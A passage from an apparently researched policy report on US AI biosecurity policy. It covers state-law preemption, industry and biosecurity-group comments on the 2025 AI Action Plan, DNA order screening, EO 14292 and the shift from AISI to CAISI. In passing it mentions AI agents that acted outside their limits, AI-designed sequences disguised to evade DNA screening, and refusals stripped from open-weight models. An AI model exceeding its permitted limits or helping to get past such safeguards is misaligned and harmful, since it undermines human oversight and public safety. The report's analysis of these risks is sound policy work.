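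An outbreak would not stop at a state border, which supports the same conclusion. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption at a debate in Washington. But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

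Companies also object to the practical burden of following many different state laws. The lawyer Oliver Roberts argued in *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that AI companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards and reporting requirements, and that California could in effect set policy for the whole country. He described a narrower form of preemption that would cover only state rules on training, testing and deploying frontier models. States could still regulate how people use AI, for example in job interviews. Roberts admitted that legislators might find even this line hard to draw.

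Preemption might also have helped AISI, which could test models only if developers volunteered them. Legal protection might have persuaded more developers to take part. Officials would then have seen more models before release, when developers can still fix problems, and AISI's staff would have learned from each test how to improve the next.

### The objection that optional tests would replace binding rules

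The main objection is that voluntary tests and state laws serve different purposes. *The Safe Harbor Trap* distinguishes harmonisation, which aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, from substitution, which treats compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another. It argues that OpenAI was asking for substitution. Federal tests may involve classified information, their results need not be public, and states cannot enforce the tests. The paper considers preemption justifiable only if the federal standard gives at least as much protection as the state laws it replaces.

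A federal test can measure whether a model answers dangerous biological questions correctly at the time of the test. A state can require a company to publish its safety procedures, protect employees who report problems, and notify officials if there is evidence that its model helped someone make a biological weapon. The state does not need classified knowledge for any of this, and a company that has passed a federal test might still have something to report months later. Federal expertise is therefore a good reason to leave testing to federal officials, but a weaker reason to stop states from imposing other duties.

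OpenAI also did not specify which models a participant would have to submit, whether a participant would lose its protection if it left the partnership, or what it would have to do after a bad result. Under the terms as written, a developer could learn from federal testers that its model gave substantial help with a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still be protected from state rules on frontier model security. Congress could have prevented this by making the protection depend on how a company responded to the results, but OpenAI did not propose that condition.

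In March 2025, states had few binding rules of this kind. SB 1047 had failed, and most of the 781 bills were only proposals. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law after the submissions. A policy specialist who worked on it told The New Republic that it was the first American law to state clearly that catastrophic risk from the most advanced models was worth taking seriously. OpenAI and Google were therefore mostly asking Congress to block future state rules when there was no federal law to take their place.

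Commenting on a House bill in 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, proposed a compromise of narrower preemption and stronger federal authority. It criticised the moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 because the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". By that standard, OpenAI's offer was better, since it would have given the government information and access to some models. But the partnership was voluntary, so officials would have had no authority over a developer that chose to ignore them.

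### What became of the exchange

Congress has not enacted the exchange OpenAI proposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve any state law more protective than the bill.

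Voluntary testing went ahead without preemption. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI, as the institute was then called, test early versions of their models, in some cases with safeguards reduced or removed. According to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026), CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 assessments. The agreements weaken the argument that companies needed relief from state law before they would volunteer, but do not refute it, because the administration was already trying to override state laws when the companies signed, and they may have expected it to succeed.

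OpenAI has since abandoned the position it took in March 2025. On 9 September 2026, after several incidents in which its AI agents acted outside their limits, Lehane wrote that the risks of AI-accelerated AI development required "more than voluntary commitments". The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that the company wanted Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting for the most advanced systems, and would support state legislation until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and cited the recent jump in what models can do. One of the bills, AB 1864, would require makers and suppliers of synthetic DNA to adopt controls that reduce access to potentially dangerous sequences, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias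 para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

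## Submissions from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, submitted a three-page comment on 14 March 2025 that listed its member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum develops common practices for managing the most serious security risks of frontier models, and it told the White House that it concentrates on CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Although one of its three lines of work is the "biosafety and biosecurity of frontier AI", its submission contains no requests about DNA orders, customer verification or biodefense funding.

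### What the Forum requested

The Forum asked the government to keep investing in "AI metrology and measurement", meaning rigorous tests that other researchers can repeat. The biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the need. Anthropic chose its own tasks, graders and thresholds, and if another company chose differently, nobody could say which model was more dangerous. The Forum thought NIST and the national laboratories were well placed to improve the methods, and wanted specialists in the relevant dangers to take part as well as AI experts.

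The Forum also asked for programmes in which government experts evaluate models that developers volunteer, both before and after release. Tests after release can catch problems that appear only once many people are using a model, such as a new way of getting around its refusals. The Forum justified a federal role by saying that the government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN weapons that "does not exist outside of government". It proposed dedicated test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's research centres. More testing capacity would also help officials learn what foreign models could do.

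The remaining requests were for information-sharing among the national security agencies and closer work with foreign testing bodies. The Forum named the British institute but not its American counterpart, AISI, although Anthropic had made preserving AISI its first request on testing. In the week after the deadline, Platformer's column *America crafts an AI action plan* described AISI as "currently being gutted". The Forum may have thought it wiser to praise NIST, AISI's parent agency, than to defend an office that the previous administration had set up.

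The text contains few commitments, probably because six competitors with different aims had to accept it. It does not mention preemption or mandatory testing, and it proposes no budget and no consequence for a model that performs badly.

The Forum had a better reason than its members for leaving out DNA orders, since its purpose is to make frontier AI safer and no DNA seller belongs to it. But it told the White House that its biosecurity work includes "threat models", which describe how an attacker might get from an intention to a weapon. Any threat model for a virus made from synthetic DNA must include the attacker obtaining the DNA. The Forum's requests dealt only with what an AI model might contribute before or after that step.

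### Energy, open models and existing law

Microsoft, Amazon and other companies also filed separately. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, published when the government released the comments, summarised the submissions of eight companies. The table below uses it for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. For the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the table uses *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, a summary by three of the firm's staff (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). An "open" model in the table is one that people can download and run themselves.

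| Company | Main requests and positions |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission lines; compatible international standards; training in practical uses of AI; cloud services in place of agencies' own data centers |
| Microsoft | A modern electric grid; permits for data centers; American production of grid parts and AI hardware; government data for training models; laws against deepfake fraud; AI for defense and cybersecurity |
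| Meta | No restrictions on open models; federal use of open models; an executive order that training on public data is fair use; opposition to differing state rules |
| Mistral AI | Support for open models; antitrust enforcement; restraint in controlling exports of chips and AI; international cooperation |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal rather than state leadership on AI models; enforcement of existing laws against harmful uses; a public institute offering startups computing, data and evaluation tools; support for open models |

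None of these requests concerns biological weapons, DNA screening, customer verification or biodefense. PYMNTS mentioned biological weapons only in its entry for Anthropic, but it gave each company just a few lines. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, published a longer comparison that credited Google and two think tanks with proposals on CBRN risks. Its discussion of security left out OpenAI, whose submission used the abbreviation once. These summaries could also have missed a passing reference in Microsoft's or Amazon's submission. The summaries are better evidence that biosecurity was not a priority for these companies than that they never mentioned it.

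Microsoft supported laws against deepfake fraud, so it was willing to ask for rules on at least one kind of misuse. Microsoft and Amazon also asked for changes well outside the AI industry, in power generation and the electric grid. Those changes would have helped them get the electricity they needed, whereas DNA screening would have brought them no direct commercial benefit.

Companies that favoured open models presented them as good for the country. IBM (2025), which filed on 28 February, put the adoption of American open-source AI first among its four priorities and called for a "permissive regulatory regime". Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for sharing models, made a similar case in *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), arguing that open systems and open science help AI meet the "highest standards of security". This claim was about AI in general rather than biology.

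Andreessen Horowitz made the clearest argument against safety rules for developers. The firm wanted the government to "regulate harms, not AI model development". It compared AI to computers, saying the law punishes people who use a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. It argued that rules based on "speculative fear" would burden startups most, since some have no lawyer. It wanted officials to enforce existing laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust instead, and to fill any gaps they found.

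The approach is plausible for fraud, where a court can order the offender to repay the victim. It works less well for an engineered pathogen, because punishment comes after people have died and may not deter an attacker who expects to die too. The firm's summary does not discuss such a case. DNA screening would have suited the firm's principle, and an investor worried about rules for model developers could have proposed it as the alternative.

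### How common biosecurity requests were

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) is the most detailed count of the comments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, published it five days after the government released the comments. IFP had first built a database of 33 selected comments, according to the Open Source Initiative, and then extended it to all 10,068.

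IFP attributed 9,313 of the comments to individuals and found that more than 90% of these were very short and had no real policy content. It selected 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. It used AI to split these into 4,784 recommendations, which it grouped to find 20 main topics. IFP gave each recommendation one or more topic labels, so the topic totals overlap. Within the topics that interested it most, it grouped recommendations that called for similar actions and described the largest themes.

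Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations, security 721, talent and education 662, and "evidence of risks" 605. Export controls had 194 and open-source AI 156. IFP's account gives no figure for biosecurity and mentions biology only as a science that AI could advance. The security recommendations it describes cover protecting models and data centers, defending against cyberattacks, and mandatory red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Under evidence of risks, it describes standard evaluations, incident reporting and funding for a body such as AISI.

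Biosecurity organisations did ask for DNA screening, but their requests could easily go unnoticed in IFP's count. A recommendation to make screening compulsory might have gone under security, health care, or standards and regulation, alongside hundreds of others. Ten such recommendations, each from a different organisation, would have made up about 0.2% of the total. The count is good evidence that biosecurity was not a leading subject of the consultation, but it doesn't show how many organisations raised it.

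IFP also did not explain why it worked with 721 comments, when subtracting the individuals from the total leaves 755, the number that IAPP attributed to organisations and academics. It gave 721 as the number of security recommendations too, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. It published no error rate for the AI's sorting. IFP (2025) had also filed a submission itself, so it was counting recommendations in a debate it had taken part in. These problems matter when comparing the exact size of two topics, but they hardly affect the finding that biosecurity was not prominent.

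IAPP reached a compatible result with a different method. It compared organisations' comments with the finished Action Plan to see which proposals matched common requests and which seemed to come from the administration. The common requests it found included AI education, energy and cooperation between government and industry. It attributed the plan's emphasis on "woke AI" mostly to the White House. IAPP did not discuss the plan's biosecurity section in either category.

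IFP also found that frontier AI developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement with other countries, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Think tanks concentrated more on security and export controls. The requests from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fit the pattern for developers, but Anthropic built its first proposal around evidence of biological risk, and the Frontier Model Forum devoted much of its submission to better ways of collecting such evidence. A company could therefore leave biological risk out of its own submission and still support work on it through the Forum, with little effect on its other priorities.

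### Meta's case for open-weight models

Meta had more reason than most companies to discuss biological misuse because it released its Llama models as open weights. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. A company that keeps its weights private can block a user or tighten its filters, but Meta could do neither for a copy on someone else's computer.

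Meta gave its submission to Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic. He reported that most of the document argued for open-source AI and that it did not contain the word "safety". The missing word is weak evidence that Meta ignored biological weapons, since Anthropic used "safety" only in the name of the AI Safety Institute and still wrote more about biological weapons than OpenAI or Google did. But the column quoted Anthropic's warning about R1 and biological weapons and attributed nothing similar to Meta, and neither did PYMNTS. Meta probably left the subject out.

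According to Platformer, Meta feared that the administration might put export controls on open models, and argued that this would let DeepSeek and other Chinese companies set the global standard. Meta also recommended open models to federal agencies as more secure and easier to adapt, according to PYMNTS.

The same reasoning partly applies to biological weapons. If anyone can already get dangerous answers from R1, withholding an equally capable American model does little to protect the public. In a passage quoted by Just Security, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued more broadly that restricting open models at that point would not improve public safety. It also called for voluntary standards for releasing them safely. Some of the 156 recommendations on open source in IFP's database likewise concerned evaluating the risks of open models and defining responsible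 release.

The argument holds only if the American model is no more capable than what attackers can already get. If a company releases a model that gives better biological advice than any other open model, it adds to the danger. Meta would need to test for this before each release. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Meta, had requested government testing that could have helped.

DNA screening would have been particularly useful to developers in Meta's position because it does not depend on a model's refusals, so it would still work after someone had removed them.

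## Submissions from biosecurity organisations: the requests for DNA order screening

Several research and advocacy organisations asked the White House for DNA order screening in March 2025. Their requests built on the 2024 Framework and its condition on federal life-science grants. Like the AI companies, most also wanted federal experts to test AI models for biological risks.

### Keeping the 2024 Framework in force

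The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the most detailed case for keeping the Framework. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) argued in the centre's submission, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, that an attacker needs physical materials, and they called the Framework "one of the last lines of defense" against biological misuse.

The centre runs a website that lists the sellers that have attested to following the Framework, and it said it was getting many questions about whether the Framework still applied. Many sellers had asked to join the list before OSTP moved the deadline to April 2025. The centre expected that attestations had slowed since then because nobody knew what the new administration would do, but it gave no figures.

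Hopkins and colleagues therefore asked the White House to reaffirm the Framework, postpone the 26 April deadline "by a couple of months", and ask buyers and sellers what guidance would help them. They supported screening but sought a delay because laboratories were unlikely to change suppliers for a rule that might disappear. The centre also worried that, without direction from the White House, agencies might never write the tighter standard due in October 2026 into their grant conditions.

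This request would have left existing duties unchanged, so grant holders would still have had to meet the condition and funding agencies would still have enforced it. The centre did not propose public money for screening, so sellers and their customers would have kept paying for it.

NTI | bio, the biosecurity programme of the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, wanted a stronger Framework. In *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran asked the administration to commit to updating it every two years because biotechnology and AI were advancing quickly. HHS had taken 13 years to replace its first guidance on screening, and a fixed schedule would have made another such delay less likely.

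Carter and Teran acknowledged that the Framework came from Executive Order 14110, but also traced it to the DNA industry's own voluntary commitments and to the federal guidance of 2010 and 2023. That longer history could make it easier for an administration that had just revoked the order to keep the Framework.

They also asked the United States to lead international efforts to promote screening, since companies sell synthetic DNA in many countries. Among foreign sellers, the Framework could influence only those that wanted customers with American grants. Carter and Teran did not suggest a treaty, trade condition or international body to influence the others, or say who would pay for the effort.

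### Sequences that AI designs or disguises

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) is a non-profit partnership of public and private organisations whose members include many of the scientists and engineers who use synthetic DNA. It supported the Framework but wanted the government to prepare it for AI-designed sequences.

Sellers check the protein that an order encodes as well as its DNA, so changing a toxin gene's DNA without changing the protein is a poor way to hide it. But an AI design tool might change the protein itself while preserving what it does. EBRC called this "obfuscation" and distinguished it from "de novo" sequences, which AI designs from scratch and which may not resemble anything in a seller's database.

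EBRC made four requests on screening:

- fund NIST to find out, with the industry, how far AI-generated sequences can get past screening now or might in future, and to develop better methods;
- direct NIST to support tools that detect and label AI-generated sequences and record where they came from;
- fund NIST and HHS to keep writing guidelines and standards for screening such sequences;
- give a federal agency or outside partner the job of supporting sellers' screening, for example by verifying how well it works.

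Verification would have filled the largest gap in the Framework, its reliance on sellers' own attestations. A tester could send a seller disguised sequences and count how many the seller caught. EBRC did not say whether the tests would be compulsory or what would happen to a seller that failed. It said the federal government should pay for the research and standards.

The labelling proposal is a weaker defence against attackers. A label helps a seller only if the designer used a tool that adds one and left it in place, and an attacker has a strong reason to remove it. Labels might still help sellers sort legitimate orders more quickly.

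### Lighter checks for trusted buyers

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wanted the administration to "maintain and strengthen" the Framework by matching customer checks to risk, as banks do. Trusted buyers would face less paperwork, and sellers would concentrate on high-risk orders. OSTP had already moved in this direction with its September 2024 revision. The group also wanted HHS to consult AISI and regularly update its list of dangerous sequences as AI revealed new vulnerabilities. None of the AI companies proposed giving AISI, which tested AI models, a role in DNA order screening.

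In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation returned to the subject in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*. The group warned about split orders and pointed out that shorter pieces are easier to join together. It also wanted Congress to write into law a process for updating the screening rules, so that officials could respond to new threats without new legislation each time.

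Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) submitted *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense policy think tank. They recommended better screening by DNA sellers and by cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A cloud laboratory could supply some of the practical skill that an attacker lacks, so the proposal covered a step that the Framework did not. They also called for biodefense investments that emphasise "adaptability and speed". In their list of recommendations, they did not specify who would have to comply with the screening, pay for it or enforce it.

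The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, warned in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) that AI was increasingly able and willing to coach terrorists on designing new biological weapons. Its first priority was third-party national security audits of advanced AI. The executive summary lists five further proposals, including protection against drone attacks, but not DNA screening. However, the first recommendation in the group's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* was to require cloud laboratories and DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

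That recommendation would have bound sellers directly. In their Action Plan requests, Johns Hopkins, NTI | bio and Americans for Responsible Innovation all relied on the Framework, and none proposed extending it to buyers without federal money, although CSET had already pointed out that gap. The groups may have judged that a White House opposed to new burdens was more likely to keep an existing rule than to ask Congress for a broader one.

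### Tests for the worst biological outcomes

Johns Hopkins put testing AI models first among its four recommendations and the Framework third. It wanted AISI, "or its equivalent", to develop tests and then standards. It thought current frontier models could not yet lead to biological harm on a very large scale, but might be able to within a year or two.

The companies' submissions said little about what the government should test for. Johns Hopkins proposed starting with abilities that could contribute to a national or global mass-casualty event. In 2024 it had gathered specialists in biology, AI and national security, who identified seven such abilities, including designing new virus subtypes that evade immunity and traits that let a pathogen spread within or between species. AISI would build standard tests for these abilities, outside evaluators could run them, and AISI could certify the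 evaluators.

The Johns Hopkins centre argued that a short list would also save companies money, because a developer told only to guard against biological risks in general might run dozens of expensive tests and still miss the important one. AI companies had consistently told the centre that they wanted the government to say which biological risks mattered most. The centre did not ask for a law requiring developers to run the tests, so its proposal was closer to the companies' voluntary schemes than to mandatory testing.

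The centre suggested that the administration work with Congress on AISI's budget, perhaps through an updated Future of AI Innovation Act. It said the existing bill authorised between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. This is a small sum for an institute that was supposed to recruit leading experts and test the world's most advanced models.

NTI | bio and EBRC also addressed AI models trained on biological data. Carter and Teran wanted research on safeguards for these models and for AI agents that carry out laboratory work, because the methods for testing both were underdeveloped. EBRC asked AISI to define thresholds for harmful biological and chemical abilities and to develop further "reporting and oversight mechanisms" for models that crossed them. Such oversight would have gone further than anything OpenAI or Google proposed in March.

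Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the most direct way of making AI companies act. Any developer of state-of-the-art models that received a government contract would have to show that its systems had robust safeguards against helping to create biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI had wanted easier access to contracts as a reward for voluntary testing, whereas this proposal made safeguards a condition of getting one. The companies would presumably pay for the safeguards, and contracting officials would enforce the condition. The requirement would not have applied to developers that sold nothing to the government.

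The group suggested a published set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as one way to check. Johns Hopkins pointed out that testers cannot use written questions to examine models trained on biological data, because those models do not produce ordinary language.

Johns Hopkins also asked for investment in biological data and computing power, because it considered the lack of them the main obstacle to using AI against outbreaks. Better data could help AI predict how viruses mutate or detect an outbreak early. The centre supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would make permanent the National Science Foundation's pilot of a national pool of computing and data for researchers. But it cautioned that some public datasets could help people design more virulent pathogens, and asked the government to weigh that risk when deciding what to release.

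### Screening as an advantage for American companies

In its submission, Johns Hopkins described biosecurity as a good investment for national security and "the Market". It argued that the American DNA sellers that led on safety also led in sales, and that almost all the companies offering screening tools to sellers were American. It said procurement rules like the Framework would bring more business to both the sellers and the screening companies. Johns Hopkins drew a parallel with medicines, medical devices and cybersecurity, where strong American industries have grown alongside outside testing. It also thought that an attack involving an American AI model could make the whole industry lose the public's trust and its position abroad.

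The evidence for the sales argument is thin. It consists of a market research report and the membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which includes several of the largest sellers. There is no comparison with sellers that do not screen. Large companies may screen because they can afford to, so their size does not show that screening increases sales. The argument about trust is more plausible, because a single attack could lead to harsh regulation of every seller or developer, including the careful ones.

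Carter and Teran made a different economic argument, that international screening would create a "level playing field" for American companies. A seller that screens spends money on software and staff, and sometimes delays or refuses an order. A foreign competitor that doesn't screen can sell more cheaply and quickly to customers who have no federal grants. If other countries adopted similar rules, American sellers would no longer lose business because they screen. This argument assumes that screening has a cost, and does not depend on showing that safety makes a company successful.

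In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that mandatory screening in the United States would put all sellers on equal terms, give them one clear standard and create demand for better screening technology. It added that sellers already serving federally funded customers would face little new work.

The emphasis on competitiveness probably came largely from the White House's language. In order 14179, Trump named "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the goals of American dominance in AI. Johns Hopkins ended its submission with those goals, and Americans for Responsible Innovation used "National Security" and "Human Flourishing" as headings. Since OSTP had criticised order 14110 as a burden, anyone defending a rule that came from it also had reason to show that the rule helped business. In October 2025, in response to a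 later OSTP request about regulatory reform, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) presented the release of an updated Framework as removing a barrier to AI development.

The AI companies also wrote at length about competing with China, but mainly to support their requests on energy, export controls and relief from state laws. They treated biological weapons as a national security problem on which the government has information that companies lack. They needed little commercial argument because they were proposing that officials do the testing at public expense. Screening imposes costs on private sellers and laboratories, so its supporters had to explain why business should accept it.

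The biosecurity groups also used national security arguments. Carter and Teran wrote that preventing the use of AI to engineer a dangerous pathogen was a vital national interest, and in March Americans for Responsible Innovation based its case for screening entirely on the danger of terrorism.

### The cost to researchers and the case against restrictions

None of these organisations opposed screening, and two groups that might have objected did not discuss it. FASEB (2025), a federation of biological research societies, wrote about research integrity, privacy and training in the use of AI. It asked agencies not to add to scientists' workloads when they set up AI training, but it did not mention the cost of buying DNA from approved sellers. The R Street Institute (2025), which promotes free markets, welcomed the end of order 14110, but its submission was written by its cybersecurity team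 and dealt only with cybersecurity and privacy. Their silence is weak evidence that researchers and free-market organisations accepted the Framework, and the other 10,000 comments may well include objections.

Rob Carlson, who studies the economics of biotechnology, made a stronger case against restrictions outside the consultation. In *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, addressed to a National Academies workshop in April 2024, he argued that restricting access to a product encourages piracy when many people can make it and demand is large. Buyers turn to unregulated suppliers or make the product themselves, and the authorities then know less than before. He wrote that the 2010 screening guidance had already created such incentives. In his view, regulators should have to show that a rule will improve security before they impose it.

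The risk is real for synthetic DNA, because a laboratory that finds sellers slow or intrusive can buy a benchtop synthesizer. The Framework reduced the risk by covering the makers of those machines and by allowing sellers to fill legitimate orders, including orders for dangerous sequences, once they had checked the buyer. The lighter checks that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would have reduced it further. The group's 2026 report also argued that low-cost screening tools were available and that rules could be adapted to different kinds of business without driving out small sellers. But strict rules for other sellers might still make a seller that does not screen more profitable.

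Carlson's demand for evidence is harder to meet. Johns Hopkins cited a Guardian journalist who bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. The fragment could not have produced a virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in sellers' checks at the time. It does not show how often the checks sellers later adopted would stop a determined buyer. Johns Hopkins, NTI | bio and EBRC gave no figures for orders refused, attacks prevented or the cost of screening to laboratories. EBRC's proposal to verify sellers' performance would have produced some of this evidence.

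## The Action Plan's biosecurity provisions compared with the requests

Before the White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the administration made two decisions relevant to the March requests. In May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 Framework and threatened to withdraw funding from grant holders who broke the new rules. In June, the Commerce Department renamed AISI and kept it running. Much of the plan's content on synthetic DNA and AI model testing continues those decisions.

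### The funding condition in Executive Order 14292

Trump signed EO 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. Most of the order restricts "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. It does not mention AI. Section 4(b) deals with synthetic DNA. In it, Trump gave the director of OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 Framework. The new version had to encourage sellers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make sure that synthetic DNA came only from sellers and equipment makers that followed it.

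Trump had revoked the order behind the original funding condition in January, so section 4(b) restored the condition on his own authority. He also attached penalties. Under section 7, agencies had to write four terms into every life-science contract and grant:

- the recipient agrees that its compliance with the order is "material" to the government's payment decisions;
- the recipient certifies that it takes no part in certain dangerous research abroad;
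- a violation by one grant recipient may count as a violation by that person's employer;
- a violator may immediately lose its current funding, and may lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The word "material" refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money and penalties from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment. A university that promised to buy from approved sellers, and knew that one of its laboratories was buying elsewhere, could therefore be sued as well as lose its grants.

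These terms put much more pressure on buyers than the 2024 Framework did, but they do less about sellers. A laboratory can check whether a company has attested to following the Framework, but not whether its software would catch a disguised toxin gene. Only the word "verifiable" in section 4(b) suggests that the sellers themselves might be tested, and Trump left OSTP to define the word.

Section 5 of Trump's order also covered buyers without federal funding. It gave OSTP 180 days to write a strategy that included screening in "non-federally funded settings", and to draft legislation for the president if the government lacked the necessary powers. This went further than Johns Hopkins, NTI | bio and Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in March. The order required revisions at least every four years, whereas Carter and Teran had wanted them every two.

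NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's stronger screening requirements but warned that other parts threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also told OSTP to replace a separate 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, one day before that policy was due to take effect and after institutions had prepared for it.

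### How AISI became CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

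He gave CAISI functions close to those of AISI. CAISI would stay within NIST, sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems, including possible back doors, and resist what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

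In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards that would not limit innovators.

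For biological risk, MacKenzie's reading fits the list of functions better, because biosecurity was one of only three risks the department named. But the word "unclassified" limited CAISI, which would have to rely on the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies for the classified tests Anthropic had in mind.

Lutnick also made CAISI the "primary point of contact" for industry on testing. This role resembles the "front door" in OpenAI's submission but lacks the legal protection that OpenAI wanted.

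### The three actions under "Invest in Biosecurity"

The biosecurity section fills the last page of text in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan predicts that AI will bring new cures and industrial uses of biology, but also "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It proposes several layers of screening, better screening tools, and later work with allies to get other countries to adopt screening. It then recommends three actions.

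The Action Plan's first biosecurity provision would require all institutions that receive federal funding for scientific research to use synthesis providers and tools with "robust" sequence screening and customer verification. The government would create ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Read literally, the requirement is broader than the one in EO 14292. The order covers agencies that fund life-science research, whereas the plan refers to scientific research in general and applies the duty to the whole institution. An engineering college with no biology grants would fall under it if it ordered DNA, and so would a university laboratory that paid with a foundation's money. The word "tools" brings in benchtop synthesizers, which the 2024 Framework also covered. But this is one sentence in a policy document, and the difference from the order may be unintentional.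 The section cites neither the order nor the Framework.

They also did not define "robust". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that sellers apply list-based screening unevenly and that it will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. If OSTP accepted comparison with a list of known sequences as robust, the requirement would do little about the disguised sequences that worried EBRC.

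The plan refers to enforcement but doesn't specify who would be checked. The penalties in EO 14292 apply to grant holders, but sellers make the attestations. On 9 July, two weeks before the plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a different approach, in which outside assessors would test sellers' screening under pressure instead of accepting "paper compliance". An official carrying out the plan could adopt either approach, or both.

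Under the second action, OSTP would bring government and industry together to develop a way for synthesis companies to share data to "screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, interprets this as an attempt to stop split orders. It proposes that NIST appoint a third party to run a database of reports of possible split orders and other suspicious behaviour. Companies would send information to the database but could not look up what a competitor's customers had bought.

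Her design handles commercial secrecy better than direct sharing would. It also goes beyond the plan's wording, which refers only to customers. Sellers could satisfy that wording by circulating the names of buyers they had refused. That list would stop a rejected buyer from trying the next company, but it would not reveal a buyer with a clean record who ordered harmless-looking fragments from four companies at once, because detecting that requires someone to compare the fragments.

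The third action is for CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions to build, maintain and update AI evaluations related to national security. The same sentence appears on the previous page, among the plan's recommendations on testing frontier models. It does not mention biology, and only its place under the biosecurity heading suggests that the evaluations should include biological tests.

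None of the three actions took effect when the White House published the plan. The plan describes itself as a set of policy recommendations, and its entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies (*2025 AI Action Plan*). To bind a university, an agency would still have to write the requirement into its grants, as EO 14292 already instructed agencies to do.

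### Testing of frontier models

On the page before its biosecurity section, the AI Action Plan says that the most capable AI models may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also gives a strategic reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in them are likely to show what its adversaries will have in the near future.

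They recommended four actions:

1. CAISI should evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", together with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks.
2. CAISI should assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, back doors and foreign influence.
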